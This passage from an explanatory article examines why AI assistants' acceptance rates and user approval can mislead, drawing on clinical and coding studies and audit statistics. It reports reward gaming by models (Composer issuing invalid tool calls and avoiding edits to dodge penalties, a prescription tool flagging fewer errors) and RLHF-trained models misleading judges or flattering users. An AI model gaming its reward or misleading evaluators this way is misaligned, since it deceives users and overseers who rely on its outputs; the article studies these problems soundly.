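Medical records are a likely place for label contamination because developers often use the written report as the correct answer for an image. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a small pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that is barely visible on an X-ray. An assistant drafts a report of "no acute findings", which stays in the patient's record. A model trained on that record would learn to label such images as normal. According to figures the paper cites, about a third of US hospitals had put generative AI into their clinical work by 2024.

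He and colleagues tested an extreme version of this process. They trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained another on the first model's reports, and so on for four generations. Every model saw the same real X-rays and started from the same pretrained version, so only the reports changed. The share of reports that described nothing acute despite a critical finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. At first, 96.2% of the reports were unique, but by the fourth generation only 0.9% were.

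The model clearly deteriorates overall, but some of the details are unclear. In one passage, detection of pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the final model reports a pneumothorax in 95% of all images and also classifies 95% of images as normal. These may be different measurements, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

No clinician reviewed the reports between generations. The experiment therefore represents a hospital where *a* and *b* are both 100% and nobody writes a report independently. Two physicians edited a separate set of 100 discharge summaries, but their edits were not used in training. They changed about 57% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, and about 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. Physicians who corrected drafts this heavily at work would put much new information back into the record.

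The first figure also shows that these models were weak to begin with. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in an AI scribe's notes. Better models would probably deteriorate more slowly, but physicians who change fewer words also add less information of their own.

Mixing real data into each round of training slowed the decline, as did selecting the better synthetic examples. Generating more synthetic text did not prevent it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a theoretical limit on how far a model's bias can grow when its outputs enter its training data. If each round adds *m* labels from people and *k* labels from the model, and training increases the bias by at most *δ*, then the total increase is at most

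*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

The limit is 2*δ* if people supply half of the new labels and 10*δ* if they supply a tenth. This result assumes that the model stays well calibrated and that the human labels are independent of it. A label that a radiologist accepted from the assistant would not be fully independent, but a hospital could easily count it as human and overestimate its protection.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

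A prediction can also change what happens to the patient. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used data from about 31,000 real hospital stays to simulate a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. When the model wrongly predicted death, clinicians who trusted it could give the patient palliative care instead of treatment. The patient then died, so the prediction looked correct in the record.

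About 10% of the patients in the data died, or 100 in a group of 1,000. With the simulated 20% false-positive rate, the model would wrongly predict death for 180 of the 900 survivors. If clinicians followed every prediction and all 180 died, every prediction of death would look correct, and the record would contain 280 deaths, almost two-thirds of them caused by the model's mistakes.

Under this assumption of blind trust, the false-positive rate kept rising as the researchers retrained the model, which predicted death for more of the patients who would have lived. In one of the tests, the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, remained stable because it measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking had hardly changed.

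Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time, and this slowed the deterioration. In another version, clinicians trusted the model less as its false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model. It didn't help with another because the clinicians judged that model by its performance on the original data, where its false-positive rate had fallen.

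These simulations are deliberately pessimistic. Clinicians don't usually withdraw treatment because of a single prediction, and a patient who is wrongly given palliative care may survive. A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), again assumes the worst case in most of its tests, but it also examines partial adoption. In one comparison, the first model had a 20% false-positive rate and half of its errors reached the record, while the second had a 10% rate and all of its errors did. Both initially corrupted about the same number of labels, but the first model deteriorated considerably less.

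The researchers attribute this result to the simulated clinicians correcting errors at random. Their corrections covered every kind of case, including errors the model was confident about, whereas a stricter threshold removed only borderline cases. Real clinicians probably catch the errors that look odd and accept the plausible ones, so their corrections may protect the next model less than the simulated corrections did.

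Cleaning the data afterwards was also hard. On a credit risk dataset, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tested identified the corrupted labels better than chance. With the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to discard every new patient whose death the model had predicted, which also discards many correct labels. Keeping the data from before the model's release helped too, since frequent updates did more damage when older data dropped out of the training set.

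### When a correct prediction looks wrong

Useful predictions can also corrupt the record. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated clinicians who act on a correct warning and save the patient. The record then shows a patient who had the signs of approaching death but survived. A model retrained on enough of these records will underestimate how dangerous those signs are.

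The researchers used data from 130,000 patients and varied how often a correct warning prevented the outcome. In one simulation, only 5% of correct warnings prevented it. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classed as low-risk, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.48, compared with 0.60 when the model had no influence. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the published version, puts the loss of specificity after one retraining at 9% to 39%.

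Saved patients may not explain the whole loss. The simulation also assumed that clinicians neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classed as low-risk, and that these patients died. If 10% of patients would normally die, the 5% of successful warnings would change four or five labels per thousand patients, and the neglect would change about four more. Such a large effect from so few changed labels is surprising, and a hospital shouldn't expect to see the same numbers.

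The basic problem does not depend on those numbers, though. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) likewise argue in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that a risk score becomes miscalibrated if developers update it after it has begun to guide treatment. Even if operators accepted every correct warning and rejected every wrong one, the patients' outcomes would still be misleading labels for the next model.

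Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients had received care because of a prediction, and separately leaving those patients out of the training data. Each step mostly restored one measure of performance in the retraining simulation, but neither restored the lost specificity. Both require the hospital to know when a prediction influenced care. A log of accepted warnings shows this only roughly, because a clinician may accept a warning and change nothing, or dismiss it and still watch the patient more closely.

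### Acceptance as a reward

When acceptance is the reward, the software scores each suggestion by whether the user accepts it, and training makes suggestions like the high-scoring ones more likely. The company doesn't need to save any examples as correct answers. It releases the new version and collects more responses. If users accept code slightly more often when it comes with a confident comment, the model will write more confident comments whether or not the code works, even if it has no intent to mislead.

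Under Cursor's simplified scheme, the average reward for showing a suggestion is the acceptance rate minus 0.25:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* − 0.25

The model can therefore get more reward by being right more often, by making its correct suggestions more convincing, or by making its wrong ones more convincing. The table shows how many percentage points each change would add to the acceptance rate at each of the two hospitals.

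| Change | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*p*) rises by five points | +2.25 | +0.25 |
| Right-acceptance rate (*a*) rises by five points | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Wrong-acceptance rate (*b*) rises by five points | +0.5 | +1.0 |

At the second hospital, making operators one percentage point more likely to accept a wrong draft raises the acceptance rate four times as much as a one-point gain in accuracy. At the first, the gain in accuracy raises it more than four times as much as the other change. In general, improving accuracy raises the acceptance rate more than making errors convincing does when *a* − *b*, which measures how well operators tell good suggestions from bad, is larger than 1 − *p*, the assistant's error rate.

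If a more fluent style raised both *a* and *b* by five points, acceptance would rise by five points at either hospital, which is more than it would rise from a five-point gain in accuracy. Style may also be easier to change, because a model can learn to sound surer of a dose much more easily than it can learn to work out the dose from a complicated chart.

Rewarding acceptance doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Operators are usually more likely to accept a suggestion if it is correct, and making correct suggestions clearer is a real improvement. Accuracy is most at risk where operators can't recognise errors, because the reward then does little to discourage those errors.

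### Training on user responses at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on users' responses. The company converts billions of tokens of interactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests on it. If the model passes, Cursor releases it, as often as every five hours. The company then compared versions by showing them to different users.

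| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements in how users responded. Some of the gain in satisfaction may have come from the shorter wait, because people are less likely to complain about an agent that answers quickly.

The same account describes two ways in which Composer gained reward without helping users. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

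The other, subtler problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty by making no edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing, and the rate of edits would have fallen sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward. Much the same loophole let the prescription tool raise its acceptance rate by flagging fewer errors.

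Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward. But they argue that exploits are also harder to get away with, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" than a benchmark. Exploiting a flaw in a benchmark just raises the model's score, but a user who asked for working software will notice if it doesn't arrive, so they see each exploit as something like a bug report.

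This argument is fairly strong for failures that users can see. A benchmark covers only the tasks and checks its designers thought of, while a programmer knows what the program is for and will soon object if the agent keeps asking questions. Even so, Cursor says it caught the avoided edits through monitoring, and doesn't say that users reported them. For the broken calls, the flaw was that a user's bad experience didn't count.

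The argument is much weaker for errors that users don't notice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits. Fifty contain a bug that users soon find and undo, and another 50 contain a bug that nobody finds, so 95% of the edits stay in the code. A new version makes 25 visible bugs and 75 hidden ones, so 97.5% of its edits stay. That is a relative increase of 2.6%, slightly more than Cursor's reported gain if that was also relative. Users would complain less, but the agent would still introduce 100 bugs, and 75 of them would remain in the code instead of 50.

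Cursor's account gives no sign that this happened, and the tests it runs before each release should catch some hidden bugs. But neither behavioural measure could show whether it did. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", increasing it must produce a better model. Users want code that still works next month, but the reward records only what they do within about an hour. If a bug surfaces a month later, the company could have released more than 100 further versions by then.

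Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help when the result is something a user can try out, such as a web page. But a large change to a payment system may be harder to check than a single edit.

GitHub's over-commented completions show that similar problems can arise even when the reward is meant to reflect code quality instead of clicks. Comments make code look better explained and don't stop it from running, so adding them is an easy way to get a higher score from a grader. Excess comments are also easy to see, which probably made this problem relatively easy to fix.

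### Training on human approval

Researchers have tested more directly whether rewarding approval makes errors harder to spot. They have mostly studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the reward. These ratings differ from acceptances at work, but both depend on how good an answer looks to the person judging.

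In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward based on people's ratings of similar answers and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

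The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
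|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely did. The last column, *b*, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and it rose by 18 to 24 points. The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on those programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

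However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious doubts about the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs in the code that, they argue, made the set-up unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They suggest these bugs may account for much of the result. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

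The original judges did approve more wrong answers, but if Chandna and colleagues are right, those answers came from models that ordinary training would not have produced. The 18-to-24-point increase should therefore not be used to estimate RLHF's usual effect. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Flawed rewards also occur in real products, as with Cursor's discarded tool calls.

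*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. When tested on product advice, the model also produced substantially more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements. On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

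### Agreeing with the user

Agreeing with people is an easy way to win their approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In human preference data that Anthropic had collected, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on predicted preferences sometimes made it less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a preference for agreement in the data biases the reward and then changes the model's behaviour.

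In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the part of the training that kept flattery in check. When a user who is wrong about a medicine gives a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, this kind of reward reinforces the mistaken answer.

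Developers have since reduced the problem in some models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's Llama, 3.1 and 3.3, which share the same original weights but differ in later training. Sycophancy fell roughly tenfold from 3.1 to 3.3. The parts of the network that the researchers link to both sycophancy and lying had hardly changed, so the new training seems to have suppressed the behaviour without removing what produces it. Sycophancy might return in situations that the training did not cover, but the fall is large enough to matter to users.

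The paper also shows how much the effect of training depends on the examples developers choose. It examines several models trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In Zephyr, a version of Mistral, sycophancy rose to 3.6 times its earlier level. When researchers used the method to discourage sycophancy, the rate fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in Google's Gemma. Building pairs that discourage sycophancy requires knowing when the user is wrong, which can't be learned from the user's own approval.

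## Field trials that measured outcomes as well as use

A few large studies recorded both how people used or rated an assistant and what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient recovered or whether somebody had to repair the code. Several of the assistants helped, but neither heavy use nor high ratings reliably showed which ones.

### Older software for reading mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which assisted radiologists long before the current generation of AI, was a great success judged by adoption. It marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist will look at them again. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US regulator first approved it in 1998, public insurance covered it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

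To find out whether computer-aided detection (CAD) worked, researchers matched mammograms to the cancers diagnosed over the following year, including those the radiologist had missed. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a comparison of 43 US facilities, seven of which had begun using CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Radiologists caught 84.0% of cancers with CAD and 80.4% before it, a difference that could be due to chance. A 2011 study, also described in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, again found more false alarms and no increase in the share of cancers caught.

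In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 500,000 read with CAD and 130,000 without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, and raised false alarms at almost the same rate, so a lack of practice may not explain the results at Fenton's facilities. Radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD caught fewer cancers when they used it. They may have looked less carefully at areas the software left unmarked, but neither study was randomised, so other differences may have contributed.

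Many specialists still believed in CAD. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, acknowledged the debate over whether it worked in practice, but argued that it would become more important if designers dealt with certain problems. Facilities could also bill for using it. Adoption therefore reflected specialists' hopes and the payments available, as well as experience with the software, and it stayed high while the software brought little or no measurable benefit.

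### Screening with AI in Sweden

Newer software has done better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI (HealthDay, 2026). In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it (Lund University). Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work and a 29% increase in cancer detection with AI (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

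These results were encouraging, but they couldn't show how many cancers the new arrangement missed. Suppose the AI gives a low score to a mammogram with a faint tumour, and the only radiologist who reads it misses the tumour too. The two count as agreeing, and there is no second reader to catch the mistake. Even if this happened often, the workload would fall and agreement would be high.

A year after a clear screening, a woman may find a lump that turns out to be an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines this as a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Agreement between readers cannot replace counting these cancers, because a tumour can grow even if every reader agreed that it wasn't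 there. Some interval cancers are new and fast-growing, and no reader could have seen them at screening, but random assignment should spread those evenly between the groups.

HealthDay reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women in total. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases, since its standard error is about 13. The trial mainly tested whether AI screening was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than standard screening by more than a set margin, and it was. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the AI didn't add false alarms as CAD did in Fenton's study.

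Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at about 80% compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The published figures, including the 29% increase in detection, imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. They found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have caught, and some might never have caused harm. Women in the AI group were less likely to have an aggressive or advanced cancer diagnosed in the following two years, so earlier detection probably helped some of them. But counting the extra cancers found would overstate how many misses the AI prevented.

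### Programmers' time and their own estimates

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a striking gap between programmers' opinions of AI assistance and its measured effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, and most recorded their screens.

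| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured effect has a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. A developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would probably have finished in 100 minutes without it, but would typically have believed that AI saved them half an hour. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. Some said that using AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

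The usage figures would not have revealed the slowdown either. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, but a rate near that would look good next to the 27% in GitHub's survey of Copilot users, even though the two products count different things. Most of the developers said they made major changes to clean up the AI's code. When they were allowed to use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected the task to take, so a company counting lines of code would have seen a large gain.

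Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and had strict standards, and the tools are now old. Someone starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might have saved a lot of time even with those tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up by more than these estimates suggest.

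Developers in METR's trial had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and found it hard to measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speed.

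Refusing to work without AI is a stronger endorsement than clicking to accept a suggestion. Developers who refuse may well be right that AI helps them, but the developers in the earlier trial believed this too, and AI slowed them down by 19%. Neither that figure nor developers' enthusiasm should be used to estimate how much current tools change developers' speed.

Surveys have the same weakness. In early 2026, 349 technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made them three times as fast, at the median, and had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

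### Merged code and later repairs

The time a coding task takes doesn't show whether the code is correct. When an open-source project merges a pull request, it accepts the whole change, and later repairs are a partial check on that decision. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for such repairs to merged pull requests that coding agents had written. They cite research in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so some of the merges they studied may have involved little checking.

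Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a fix that touched at least one of the same files. People and a language model compared each pair of changes and found that only 4.5% of the original pull requests had a fix that corrected the change itself. In a period when the researchers could compare agents with people, the rates of such fixes were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

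The changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others when they were merged. They had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer comments, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. Within a project, the best predictor of a later fix was the number of commits, or saved steps, in the change. A change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix.

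More bug fixes don't necessarily mean more bugs, because busy programmers do more of everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a company study, found that programmers followed AI-written pull requests with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests. But they also followed AI-written pull requests with new features 4.8 points more often, and the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reduced this problem by checking what each fix corrected. But agents made about 70% of the fixes to their own changes, and they may have found bugs that nobody would have looked for in human code.

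Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. By the end, 75.8% of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the human lines. The agents' lines were newer on average, so there had been less time to change them, and the result was different when the researchers adjusted for time, project and type of file. A company that judged code by the unadjusted share that survives would conclude that the agents had done better.

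| Measure | Agents' rate relative to humans' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change or deletion | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Corrective changes, mostly bug fixes | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Reverts, which undo an earlier change | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |
| Security warnings from a code scanner | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
| Severe security warnings | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |

Agents' code therefore needed repairs more often than human code, even though both changed about as often overall. The interval for reverts is too wide to show much. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes research by Kraishan in which projects reverted pull requests from Devin, a highly autonomous agent, more often than human ones, although no agent's code had more follow-up changes than human code. The scanner results are useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but scanners raise false alarms and recognise only certain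 weaknesses.

The repair figures also depend on how researchers identify bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the methods of five earlier studies to 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference between agents' and human code within projects. But whether agents' code received more corrective changes depended on how those changes were classified. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their method scored 0.94 in their own check, which covered only 100 commits labelled by one person.

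Merged code from the agents of 2025 probably needed somewhat more repair than human code, but the size of the difference is uncertain. These repair counts, like retention figures, miss any bug that nobody has found.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Kenya, has evaluated its assistant using clinicians' opinions, expert ratings and patients' recovery. The assistant, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the surveyed users said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial.

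Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial in 16 of the clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without the assistant. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription.

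Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Two physicians then reviewed each reported problem, also without knowing who had used AI or seeing the AI's advice. The outcome therefore involved expert judgment of what happened to patients after the visit, not of how good the clinician's notes looked.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the assisted group and 9% in the other. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment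 failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Expert reviews of 2,000 patient records were much more favourable. Clinicians with the assistant had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, treatment plans and the completeness of their notes. But they could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

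The assistant would have looked worse judged by acceptance than by either set of expert reviews. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The acceptance rate would be 19.5% if only full adherence counted and 76.8% if partial adherence counted too. Clinicians fully followed at most about 21% of the advice that the panel considered good. The panel thought that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

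These ratings don't prove that following more of the advice would have cured more patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks anyway, so even very good advice would be unlikely to show much benefit. But if clinicians ignored a lot of useful advice, the trial would have underestimated what the assistant could do.

### A good average can include many wrong acceptances

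A trial with a good result supports using the assistant, but it doesn't show that the accepted suggestions were correct. Suppose two clinics each treat 1,000 patients, and without an assistant each would choose the right treatment for 800. One clinic has the better assistant and accepts everything it suggests. The other has a weaker assistant, but its clinicians correct half of the assistant's errors.

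| | Accepts everything | Catches half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions (*p*) | 90% | 80% |
| Right-acceptance rate (*a*) | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate (*b*) | 100% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate (*A*) | 100% | 90% |
| Patients treated correctly | 900 | 900 |
| Accepted suggestions that are wrong | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 900 |

A randomised trial would find the same benefit at both clinics, with 100 more patients receiving the right treatment. At each clinic, 100 patients would also receive a wrong treatment that a clinician had accepted. If either clinic treated accepted suggestions as correct answers for training, about one in ten of those answers would be wrong, however convincing the trial was.

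Averages also combine the patients an assistant helped with those it harmed. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The assistant could have prevented five and caused none, or prevented 15 and caused ten. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody knows how each patient would have fared in the other group.

A trial's result may also not apply to the next version of the assistant. The MASAI researchers had to wait two years after screening to count interval cancers, and a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does could replace it many times in that period.

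## Ways to check acceptance against independent outcomes

An organisation that can't wait two years for a trial can have reviewers check a few hundred suggestions in a week or two. If it picks the suggestions at random and the assistant has not influenced the reviewers, the results are enough to estimate *p*, *a* and *b*, which the organisation can't estimate from clicks alone, however many it records.

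### A worked audit

Suppose the second hospital has logged 10,000 drafted replies. Physicians accepted 9,400 of them, and nobody knows how many were correct. The hospital takes an *audit sample*, a random sample of suggestions that someone independently checks for correctness. It gives pharmacists 300 accepted drafts and 100 rejected ones without telling them which are which. The pharmacists work out each answer from the chart before reading the draft. They find that 57 of the accepted drafts and 33 of the rejected ones are wrong.

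The hospital can then apply those shares to the whole log.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the log | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |
| Wrong in the sample | 57 of 300 (19%) | 33 of 100 (33%) | |
| Estimated wrong | 1,786 | 198 | 1,984 |
| Estimated correct | 7,614 | 402 | 8,016 |

Accuracy, *p*, is 8,016 out of 10,000, or about 80%. The right-acceptance rate, *a*, is 7,614 out of 8,016, or about 95%, and the wrong-acceptance rate, *b*, is 1,786 out of 1,984, or about 90%.

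These are estimates from a sample, so they come with a margin of error. For the 19% error share among accepted drafts, the standard error is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 300) = 0.0226

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 percentage points. Somewhere between 1,370 and 2,200 of the replies that physicians accepted were probably wrong. The margin is about 4.2 points for *p* and 3.3 points for *b*.

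The hospital has to weight the two samples because it checked one in six of the rejected drafts but only one in 31 of the accepted ones. If it added them together without weighting, it would count 310 correct drafts out of 400 and put accuracy at 77.5%. Drawing all 400 drafts from the whole log would avoid the weighting, but only about 24 of them would be rejected drafts, which is too few to estimate *b* well.

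If the pharmacists had checked only the accepted drafts, they could not have known whether the physicians were telling correct drafts from wrong ones. If all 600 rejected drafts were wrong, *a* would be 100% and *b* 75%, so the physicians would have caught a quarter of the errors without rejecting any correct drafts. If all 600 were correct, *a* would be 93% and *b* 100%, so they would have caught no errors and rejected 600 correct drafts. Physicians are telling correct drafts from wrong ones only if the rejected drafts are wrong more often than the accepted ones. Here, 33% of rejected drafts were wrong, against 19% of accepted ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

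Auditing rejected drafts matters even more when acceptance is low. The Stanford clinicians left about 80% of their drafts unused, so auditing only the used ones would leave the assistant's accuracy almost entirely unknown.

An audit of this size could easily distinguish the first hospital, where 5.5% of accepted drafts were wrong, from the second, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a version with 19% errors from one with 15%, because the margin of error on the difference between two such samples is about 6 points. It would also tend to miss rare but dangerous errors. If one accepted draft in 1,000 contains a potentially fatal dose, the log contains about nine such drafts, but a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

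### Combining a small audit with a large log

Pharmacists' time limits the size of an audit, while clicks and automatic grades take almost no effort to collect. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical method of the same name for using both. They developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. Treating the predictions as measurements gives a biased answer, and ignoring them wastes information. The method uses the careful measurements to estimate the predictions' average error, then subtracts it.

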